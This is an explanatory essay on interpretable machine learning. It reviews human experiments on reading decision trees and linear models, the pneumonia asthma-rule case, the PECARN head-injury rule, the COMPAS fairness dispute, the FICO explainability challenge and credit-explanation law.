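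A benchmark also keeps each dataset fixed, so its scores don't measure the benefit of finding faults in the data, as Rudin's team did in New York. That could make readable models look worse than they would be in a real project. Testing this would require several teams to work on the same messy data, some with readable models and others with black boxes and explanations. The teams with black boxes might find many of the same faults.

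Finally, a good average score can hide the mistakes that matter most. Imagine that two models screen 1,000 patients, ten of whom have cancer.

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 48 | 95% | 0.24 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 99% | 0.50 |

Model B has higher accuracy and a higher F1 score, but it misses three more people with cancer. If a hospital counts each false alarm as 1 and each missed cancer as 100, model A's mistakes total 248 and model B's total 505. That hospital should choose model A, although a benchmark based on either measure would rank model B first.

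## Experiments with people who read models

A benchmark can measure how accurate a small tree is, but not whether a loan officer can use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes interpretability as a latent property that can't be measured or adjusted directly. Experimenters can change something about a model, such as its number of features or whether people see its workings, and then measure effects such as how well people predict its outputs or how many of its mistakes they correct. A change that improves one of these may not improve the other. On this view, researchers have to watch people use a tree to tell whether it is interpretable.

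Small trees do well in experiments that test whether people can work out what a model will predict. Results are less encouraging in experiments that test whether seeing inside a model helps people make better decisions.

### How people read small trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues gave 69 people trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and insects. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. The participants were data-mining and artificial-intelligence researchers at a Slovenian institute, and informatics staff and students at a Croatian university. Fifty-two answered all 98 questions, and the other 17 did only the first task. They all knew something about animals, which probably made these trees easier to read than trees on an unfamiliar subject.

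People first used a tree to classify an animal from a list of its features, as a loan officer would work out the prediction for one applicant. They then said which features would have to change to put an animal in a different class, which would have to stay the same and which didn't matter. A refused applicant would want to know this about her own record. Next, they checked whether a tree agreed with a general statement about a class. Finally, they searched a tree for an unusual property of some members of a class, such as the inability of some birds to fly. An auditor would do something similar to find a group of applicants who get odd predictions.

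| Task | Correct answers, everyone | Data-mining experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 99% | about 97% |
| Explain what would change its class | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Check a general statement | 96.0% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Find an unusual property | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

Almost everyone could classify an animal, but more than a quarter of the answers in the search task were wrong, even though no tree had more than 11 leaves. So a tree that a loan officer can easily apply may still be hard for an auditor to inspect.

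Piltaver and colleagues also studied what makes a question about a tree hard. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf the reader needed to reach. In the lender's five-leaf tree, for example, an applicant with low debts reaches a leaf after two questions, while one with heavy debts and a short time in the job needs three. The classification task included 18 comparisons between shallower and deeper leaves. People took significantly longer with the deeper leaf in 13 and rated the question harder in 16, but their answers were no less accurate. In the other tasks, accuracy fell with depth, but the drop was not statistically significant.

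Extra leaves also slowed people down, but not when the answer was near the top of the tree, because a reader can ignore branches that don't apply to the animal being classified. The number of leaves mattered more when people had to check a general statement or search for something unusual, since they had to look at more of the tree.

The result was different when people rated how easy a whole tree was to understand. Across 11 trees, the average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves (1 is a perfect match) but only 0.57 with the tree's depth. This fits Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed for a single prediction. It also suggests that people could follow one applicant's path through the lender's 500-leaf tree, which never takes more than nine questions, but would find the whole tree very hard to understand. But Piltaver and colleagues warn against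 applying their results to large trees, and 500 leaves is far more than any tree they tested had.

They proposed a new measure of readability, a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves. If each leaf's weight is the share of cases that reach it, the sum is the average number of questions per case. For example, if 80% of applicants reach a leaf after two questions and 20% after three, the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. A lender could reduce this average by classifying the most common kinds of applicant near the top of the tree. With equal weights, the measure had a correlation of 0.74 with people's ratings of whole trees, which was weaker than the correlation for the simple count of leaves.

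The wording of a question and the way a tree is drawn can matter too. People were slower and less accurate when they had to check a negative statement instead of a positive one, and this made more difference than depth or the number of leaves. The researchers also showed people pairs of trees and asked which was easier to understand, on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, people favoured a colour-coded diagram over a plain-text version by 2.3 points, a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.9, and meaningful names over meaningless ones by 1.5. They favoured placing the shallower branches on the left over a random arrangement by only 0.6, and almost half saw no difference. These ratings are opinions, and nobody measured whether the preferred drawings led to better answers. People had also used the preferred style of diagram throughout the earlier tasks, which may have biased them towards it.

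### Tables, worksheets and diagrams

A decision table can show the same decisions as the four-leaf loan tree. Every applicant fits exactly one row, and a dash means that the answer doesn't matter.

| Debts above 40% of income? | Missed payment? | Five years in the job? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | Repay |
| No | Yes | – | Default |
| Yes | – | Yes | Repay |
| Yes | – | No | Default |

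*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of features. Participants classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and they voted tables the easiest to use.

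Piltaver and colleagues point out that the participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats. In their own experiment, students did much worse than experts at some tasks, so they suspect that tests on students alone may be biased. Still, many people who might want to check a lender's model would also be beginners. If these people find a table easier to use, the lender can present the model as one without changing its predictions.

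In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues compared trees with models that require arithmetic. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, in random order. The features were letters with numerical values, so nobody could answer from general knowledge.

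Participants first worked out the model's answer, yes or no, for an input. They then saw the same input with one value changed and had to say what the new answer would be. The tree was an ordinary diagram. For the other two models, participants filled in a worksheet that took them through each multiplication and addition. For the "what if" question, they could look at their completed worksheet but had no blank one for repeating the calculation.

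| Model | Worked out the answer | Answered "what if" | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone guessing at random would get half the answers right in each task. People did significantly better than that in every case except the "what if" question about the neural network. Slack and colleagues count a model as locally interpretable only if people can do both tasks, so only trees and logistic regression qualified.

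The test conditions favored the network, which was tiny and came with a worksheet that told people exactly what to calculate. Even so, some needed more than 30 minutes. The comparison between trees and logistic regression is harder to interpret because people looked at a diagram for the tree but filled in a form for the regression, and some may have struggled with the form.

Slack's participants got nearly a quarter of their answers about trees wrong, compared with about one in forty for Piltaver's participants, who classified animals. Piltaver's participants worked in or studied computing, and their trees were small, with familiar feature names. Slack's participants came from the general public and had to compare meaningless letters with numerical thresholds, in trees with no limit on depth. Any of these differences could account for the gap. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence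 lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how small changes would affect it. A lawyer would have more time and a stronger reason to be careful, but could not safely rely on a single check of a tree that produced this many errors.

Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations a computer needs for one prediction is a good guide to how hard the model is for a person. In their count, an answer five questions down a tree takes 17 operations and an answer ten questions down takes 32. People took longer as the number rose. They also made more mistakes with trees, but their accuracy with the other two models showed no clear trend. For a tree, the measure counts only operations on the path a case follows, rather than every node, which fits the finding that depth matters most when people classify a case.

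### Why size is an imperfect guide

Programs that search for readable trees usually penalize each leaf, on the assumption that people understand smaller models better. In 2000 Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown this, or that size was the only thing that mattered. There is now some evidence for the first claim, as over 90% of Piltaver's participants thought that a tree with 4 leaves was easier to understand than one with 10.

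A model's size may affect people's speed more than their accuracy. Slack and colleagues describe six experiments by Isaac Lage and others, with 900 participants in total, on models made of if-then rules. People took longer with more complicated sets of rules, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy. An extra minute per decision would matter to a loan officer who reads a hundred of them, though it may not to an applicant who reads one.

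The computer scientist Alex Freitas has criticised using size as the only measure of whether people can understand a model. His work led Piltaver and colleagues to test the depth of the leaf a reader needs, which a count of leaves doesn't capture. Two trees can each have ten leaves, but one may settle most cases after two questions while the other usually needs five. A count of leaves also doesn't measure whether the questions mean anything to the reader.

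People may find a short, easy-to-follow model unconvincing. *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes three properties. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know. It is more plausible if they are more likely to accept it as an explanation. A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but conflicts with what people know about the weather. A model that always predicts the most common outcome is even easier to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

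One study tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. It collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about rules that programs had learned from data on four topics. It found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and for two of the topics they weakly preferred longer ones.

One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination of facts to be more probable than one of them alone. Suppose a lender says it expects an applicant to default because she has heavy debts. It could instead mention heavy debts, a recent move and a new job. The second explanation applies to fewer people, but it may sound more convincing because it gives a fuller picture of someone in difficulty.

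This makes popularity a risky test of explanations. If readers find longer explanations more convincing, a lender that surveys its customers might keep the superfluous conditions that Izza and colleagues found on many paths. But the preference was weak and appeared for only half of the subjects, and the judgements don't show whether people could apply the longer rules correctly.

### What people like and what helps them predict

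Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, measured both preference and understanding. They showed 231 people a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. A decision tree controlled when the car changed lanes or slowed down. It served as the car's policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation.

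Participants watched four eight-second clips and chose from five options what the car would do next. They then repeated the tasks with an explanation of the policy, which each person received in one of four forms: the tree itself, a written description of the tree, a version of that description with simpler language and indentation, or a short computer program. Afterwards they rated how useful and easy to use the explanation was.

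People who had the tree predicted the car's behaviour best. Using a regression to allow for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that the tree led to about 1.3 more correct predictions out of four than the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than the original text. They also totalled each person's confidence ratings, adding those for correct predictions and subtracting those for wrong ones, and measured how much the total changed after the person saw the explanation. This change could range from −8 to 8, and was 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text.

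Yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. The text described the same tree accurately but helped people less with the task, so their preference differs somewhat from the one Lipton warned about, which was for clear but false explanations. A company that asked its customers which format they wanted would choose the text, even though testing their predictions would favor the tree.

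The tree's advantage did not extend to people with little experience of computer science, who predicted better with the simplified text. Many loan applicants would be more like this group. Comments from participants who had received the program suggest that an unsuitable explanation can be worse than none. One said the program had made them doubt their original choice instead of reassuring them.

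### Estimating prices with a model that people can see

Someone who can predict a model's output still has to decide when to trust it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied how people do this in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had one with eight features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Within each group, about half could see the model's weights (a clear model) and the rest could not (a black box). All participants could see all eight features of every apartment.

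The researchers gave both models the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' predictions were the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Since the predictions were the same, any difference in people's behavior had to come from what they saw of the model. This is an advantage over comparing a real decision tree with a real neural network, where one model's predictions might be better.

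The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group that had no model. After practising on ten apartments with known prices, each participant considered twelve more. People with a model first guessed what it would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They only needed to remember that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed its predictions. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than the group without one, but they would have done better still, on average, if they had copied the model.

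People who saw the clear two-feature model said they were slightly more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their extra confidence had no visible effect on their estimates, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment. An experimenter who only asked people how much they trusted the model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how they would use it.

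The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One, which they had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them in a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people with a black box did, so their estimates were worse.

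The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Here, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model, but it made their estimates of the actual selling price less accurate. The group without a model did better than the groups with one.

New York prices are unusually high, so participants from elsewhere might have been reluctant to question the model. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The main results were the same. On ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight weights were the least accurate at guessing the model's predictions, followed them least closely and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. It supports Rudin's preference for models with few parts,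 since showing people a long formula seems to have been worse than showing them none.

### Why seeing the weights made a mistake harder to correct

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a common measure of how far people move towards what an adviser tells them:

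weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Suppose someone first estimates $800,000, the model predicts $1,200,000, and she changes her estimate to $1,000,000. She has moved halfway to the model's prediction, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had copied it. The weight people gave the clear two-feature model did not differ significantly from the weight they gave the eight-feature black box. Describing the black box's predictions as coming from a human expert also made no significant difference.

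This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people in the earlier experiments may have been too busy with the weights to notice the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In this experiment, making their own estimates first may have drawn people's attention to it.

Participants may also have been influenced by a number they had already written down, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the first two experiments, that number was their guess about the model's prediction. People with the clear two-feature model could guess its prediction well, so for the unusual apartments they may have written down a price that was much too high. People with a black box often assumed the model would allow for the strange layout and wrote down a lower price. In the third experiment, the number was their own first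 estimate.

The fourth experiment was designed to separate these explanations. All 800 participants saw the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box, and none had to guess its predictions. The test included two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was only 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account.

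| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Correcting the model's mistake with three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse with a clear model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse with a clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates first | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing; a warning for half | Worse with a clear model and no warning; no significant difference with the warning |

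Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the inflated predictions if they saw the weights. Anchoring on a guess about the model can't explain this, because they hadn't made one. With the warning, both groups corrected more of the error, and the difference between clear and black-box models was no longer significant. The researchers conclude that the clear model had overloaded people with information, so they missed what was odd about the apartment.

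That is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. The warning both pointed out the unusual layout and told people to take it into account. It would therefore also have helped anyone with a clear model who may have noticed the three bathrooms but still trusted a formula that visibly included bathrooms. If the amount of information were the whole problem, eight weights should also have hidden the mistake much better than two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of that kind in the earlier experiments. Asking participants afterwards whether they had noticed the layout would have helped settle the matter.

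### From apartment prices to loans and courts

The result bears on Rudin's argument that a judge can allow for missing facts more easily with a readable score than with an opaque one. The two-feature model left out the number of bedrooms. People who saw its weights could see this, but without a warning they adjusted for it less than people who saw no weights, which suggests that being able to see what a model ignores doesn't ensure that people will act on it.

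There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to a court. The participants were members of the public doing a short task for $1.00 to $2.50, while a judge or loan officer would use the same model many times and might learn its weaknesses. The model was also linear, whereas a tree shows the conditions that apply to one case, which could distract a reader from an unusual fact or draw attention to it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results might differ with decision trees, experts or other subjects. Details of their models may also have affected the results. For example, the eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which some people may have taken for a mistake.

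The experiments compared people who saw a simple model with people who received the same advice without seeing how the model produced it. They did not include post-hoc explanations, so they don't support explaining a black box instead of using a readable model. Like the simple model, an explanation would have given people more to read, and it might have had the same effect.

The researchers suggest several changes to how organisations present models. A program could warn users about unusual cases, and the fourth experiment gives some evidence that this works. Users could make their own estimate before they see the model's, which may be why people did better in the third experiment. The program could hide the model's workings until someone asks for them, although the experiments didn't test this.

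A lender could hide the weights from loan officers by default and still publish them for auditors and lawyers, who have a different job. The researchers had done something like an auditor's work themselves. They read the model's weights, saw that it would add far too much to the price for an extra bathroom, and then designed the apartments with three bathrooms. They note that this fault would have been harder to find in a black box.

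## Readable and opaque models in medicine, courts and lending

The best-known case of people finding a fault in a model by reading it comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's programs learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. A hospital that followed this rule might have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

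### How asthma came to look protective

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that learned if-then rules from the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level.

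The researchers had to tell the program how much worse it was to call a dying patient low risk than to call a surviving patient high risk. Their choice greatly changed the results on 4,352 test patients.

| Times worse | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 9.8% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 3.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 1.0% | 44.6% |

The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% in the low-risk group. They would therefore have chosen a model that was wrong about more than half of all patients, because nearly all its mistakes were classing patients who would survive as high-risk.

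Caruana and colleagues attribute the asthma rule to differences in treatment. Hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. The program used only what doctors had found around the time of admission, so it couldn't account for the later treatment.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of asthma patients would die if they stayed at home, but only 6% die in intensive care, and that 11% of other patients die. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the records show a death rate of 6% for asthma patients and 11% for everyone else. Those rates describe the past correctly, but a doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs the 20% figure, which more records of the same kind would never reveal.

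The researchers knew about this danger in general. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) say they had to assume that patients with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma rule showed them a group for whom this was probably false. A reader could see that only by knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and how hospitals treat patients who have both. Someone without this knowledge might have mistaken the rule for a medical discovery.

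Intensive care may not be the whole explanation. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports on 2,469 people with severe sepsis. Of those with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma, even though all of them were already in intensive care. Sepsis is a different illness and only 125 of the patients had stable asthma, so this is weak evidence about pneumonia, but it is a reason not to treat the usual explanation as proven.

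### Why the team passed over the neural network

Caruana and colleagues write that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. The team could have dealt with asthma by removing that feature or leaving out the asthma patients, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

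They may have given up very little accuracy. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods by the death rate among patients each method predicted would survive, and all eight were within one percentage point of each other. But in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) found that a neural network did best at predicting death or severe complications. They used records of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, and argued that even small improvements are valuable for such a common and costly disease. The cautious choice may therefore have left some patients in worse health, but nobody measured this effect.

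The rules were also less readable than the story suggests. The 1997 rule sets contained between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204, and a vote settled conflicts between them. Nobody could have worked through such a model by hand in a reasonable time, so it would fail Lipton's test of simulatability. People found the fault because each rule made sense by itself, which is closer to what Lipton calls decomposability.

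The asthma rule doesn't appear in the papers from 1995 and 1997. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and others wrote the story down two decades later. It is good evidence that such faults occur and that reading a model can expose them, but nobody tested whether a second team, given the neural network and a set of post-hoc tools, would find the same fault. A simple test would have been to switch asthma from "no" to "yes" for each patient and watch the predicted risk fall. With only 46 features, a careful team could have tried this for all of them.

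### What a newer model revealed

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model on the same patients. It had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs of features. They paired patients who died with patients who survived and measured how often each model gave the higher risk to the one who died. The additive model did so in 85.7% of pairs, compared with 84.9% for boosted trees, 84.6% for a random forest and 84.3% for logistic regression. The differences are small, but the readable model did no worse than the others on this dataset.

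The model had learned that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that the three patterns have the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about the project, says that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. The team missed this because the rule learner had no rule about chest pain. A readable model trained alongside a black box can therefore miss some of the black box's faults, since the two may learn different things from the same data.

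The researchers also found a fault in the records by reading the curves. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, and when they investigated, they found no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database stored every normal or missing value as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

Correcting an additive model is easy, but choosing the correction is not. Each term adds to a score s, which the model converts into a probability by

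risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a patient has a score of −2.2 before the asthma term, which means a risk of about 10%. If the term is −0.4, her risk falls to 7%. Deleting the term returns it to 10%, and changing it to +0.4 raises it to 14%. The records don't include asthma patients who stayed at home, so they can't show whether 10% or 14% is right. Deleting the term may also leave part of the effect in place, because wheezing is another feature in the model and its curve could carry some of the same pattern.

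Such a correction would probably make the model look worse in tests, because the test patients received the same treatment as the training patients. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the uncorrected model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know what usually happens to people with asthma. It becomes dangerous when a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

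Caruana and colleagues also built a much larger model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, far too many to read, so for each patient they sorted the terms by how much each added to the risk. For a patient with a 93% risk, the top four terms were counts of earlier hospital stays. A doctor can check such a list, but someone looking for another problem like the asthma one would have to go through the curves for thousands of terms.

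### A tree for children with head injuries

Emergency doctors use the PECARN rule to decide which children with a minor head injury can safely go without a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation. Researchers led by Nathan Kuppermann in the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) published the rule in 2009. They used recursive partitioning, the repeated splitting behind decision trees, on records of about 33,800 children.

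The rule has one version for children under two and another for older children. In the second, a doctor checks whether the child has an altered mental state, lost consciousness, vomited, had a severe accident, shows signs of a fracture at the base of the skull or has a severe headache. If all six answers are no, the child's risk is very low. These questions form a tree with a single long branch, which a doctor can use at the bedside without arithmetic.

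The researchers then tested the rule on 8,627 other children to see how well it identified serious brain injuries, such as those that led to death, surgery or at least two nights in hospital. The *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* give the results.

| | Under 2 | 2 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 2,216 | 6,411 |
| Serious brain injuries | 25 | 63 |
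| Serious injuries identified | 100% | 96.8% |
| Children without a serious injury rated very low risk | 53.7% | 58.2% |

The rule missed two of the 63 serious injuries in older children. Among older children it rated very low risk, about one in 2,000 had a serious injury. Only about 2% of the children it didn't rate very low risk had one, but the rule isn't meant to diagnose injuries.

The rule identified all 25 injuries in the younger group, but 25 is a small number. A rule that identified only 86.3% of such injuries would still find all 25 about 2.5% of the time (0.863²⁵), which is why the guidelines give a range of 86.3% to 100%. In two later studies of 3,437 children in total, the rule missed none of another 40 serious cases. The larger study had incomplete follow-up, so its researchers could have overlooked some missed injuries.

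The rule is also used outside the United States. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) rule in children*, call it commonly used and describe two Korean emergency departments where software applied it. But doctors may order a scan even when a child doesn't need one under the rule. A study planned at six hospitals in California and Texas, described in *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, aimed partly to find out why doctors scan children at very low risk.

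PECARN shows that a few plain questions can work in a life-and-death decision. These tests didn't include a black box, so they don't show that one would have done worse. PECARN's success may also owe a lot to the original study's size and well-chosen question, which would have helped any model.

### Predicting rearrest in Broward County

Rudin compares COMPAS, the secret score with more than 130 factors, with a rule list from CORELS. This program finds the best rule list the way the newer solvers find the best tree. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find this list and prove it was the best.

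```
If aged 18–20 and male:                          predict ARREST
Else if aged 21–23 with 2 or 3 prior offences:   predict ARREST
Else if more than 3 prior offences:              predict ARREST
Else:                                            predict NO ARREST
```

The prediction covers the next two years. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS make both kinds of mistake at similar rates on the Broward County data. If so, the county gained no accuracy from the other factors or from the secrecy. Similar error rates don't make either model accurate. Journalists at ProPublica, who obtained the records, found that COMPAS gave a medium or high score to about 32% of the people who were not rearrested and a low score to about 37% of those who were. The two models can also make mistakes about different people, so replacing COMPAS with the list could change the outcome for many defendants.

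Anyone can see how the list would classify them. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested, but not a 19-year-old woman with no record. It predicts no arrest for a 35-year-old man with three prior offences, but arrest if he has four. A defence lawyer could object to each of these predictions in court, and could also cite another readable model in Rudin's article, a point score for rearrest within three years. The score gives one point for being 18 to 24 and doesn't use sex. If the 19-year-old man had no other points, his estimated risk would be 50%, whereas the list simply predicts that he will be arrested.

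### The dispute about race

In 2016, ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County. It reported that the scores' errors differed between black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among people not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among people who were rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |

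The journalists also fitted a model to the scores. After allowing for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, they found that black defendants were more likely to get a high score. Rudin objects to this second part of their analysis because COMPAS may be related to race only through age and criminal history. She adds that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, whereas the journalists' model was linear.

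An invented example shows why that matters. A secret score uses only age, giving 9 points at age 20 and 3 points at both 40 and 60. Three black defendants are aged 20, 20 and 60, and three white defendants are aged 20, 40 and 60. Someone who doesn't know the formula fits a linear model to the scores using age and race. The best fit subtracts 0.15 points for each year of age and adds a full point for being black, although the score ignores race. The race term appears only because a straight line can't fit the sudden drop after age 20 and the two groups have different ages.

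Rudin's objection shows that the journalists' model can't prove that COMPAS uses race, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. If the company published the formula, people could settle the question by reading it.

But the objection doesn't affect the error rates in the table, which come from comparing scores with arrests and can be calculated without knowing how COMPAS works. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score meant much the same for both races. In ProPublica's data, about 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score were rearrested.

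Both sides can be right. Imagine two groups of 600 people, in which 300 and 200 people respectively will be rearrested. A score flags 300 people in the first group, 180 of them correctly, and 200 in the second, 120 of them correctly. In each group, 60% of the people it flags are rearrested, and it finds 60% of those who will be. Yet it wrongly flags 120 of the other 300 people in the first group, or 40%, and only 80 of the other 400 in the second, or 20%. In general,

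share wrongly flagged = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

where p is the share of the group who will be rearrested, s is the share of those people whom the score flags, and v is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. If p differs between two groups but s and v don't, the share wrongly flagged has to differ, unless the score makes no false alarms or flags none of the right people.

This applies to a rule list as much as to a secret score, so publishing the model wouldn't remove the conflict. The CORELS list doesn't mention race, but it relies on age and prior offences. If police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, black defendants will have longer records and the list will flag more of them. The list also predicts arrest, which is only a rough measure of crime. Readers can see that it counts prior offences, but they need information about policing to judge whether the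 police recorded those offences fairly, just as readers of the asthma rule needed to know about intensive care.

### A contest to explain a credit score

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, helped organise the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in 2018. Competitors received the credit histories of thousands of anonymous people with home-equity loans. They were supposed to build a black box that predicted who would default and then explain it.

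A Duke University team that included Rudin decided that the task didn't need a black box. They found that deep neural networks and older linear methods differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which was within the margin of error. They instead submitted a readable model made up of several small models that a person could understand separately, along with a website where people could change the entries in a credit history and see the effect. The judges, who were not allowed to use the website, gave the main prize to someone else. FICO ran its own evaluation and gave the Duke team a separate award.

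The contest supports Rudin's view that people often build black boxes without checking whether they need them. But it used only one dataset, and the accuracy figures come from the competitors themselves. The features were facts that lenders had long used to judge borrowers, such as late payments, and readable models usually do well on such data.

Credit records share a weakness with the pneumonia records. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If loan officers approved applicants with heavy debts only when they knew something reassuring about them, heavy debts will look safer in the records than they are. A readable model would show this surprising result, and someone who knew how the officers worked might guess the reason.

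### What the law requires

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before this debate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons. The lender can't just say that her score was too low, and official guidance says the reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The law doesn't require a particular kind of model, so a lender can use a black box if it can give accurate reasons for the decisions, which is difficult if it relies on an approximate explanation.

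Readable models make this easier but not automatic. A letter based on the path through the four-leaf loan tree would absurdly tell the applicant with the missed payment that her low debts counted against her. The additive model avoids this error because the missed payment was the only feature that raised her score.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In those two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 22 doesn't mention readable models, but a separate part of the regulation entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

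Rudin complained that this left it unclear whether an explanation had to be faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice answered part of her question in 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile-phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data in a way that person can understand, and that sending a complicated formula isn't enough. A lender could therefore publish its entire model and still fail in this duty if the model were too complicated for the applicant to follow.

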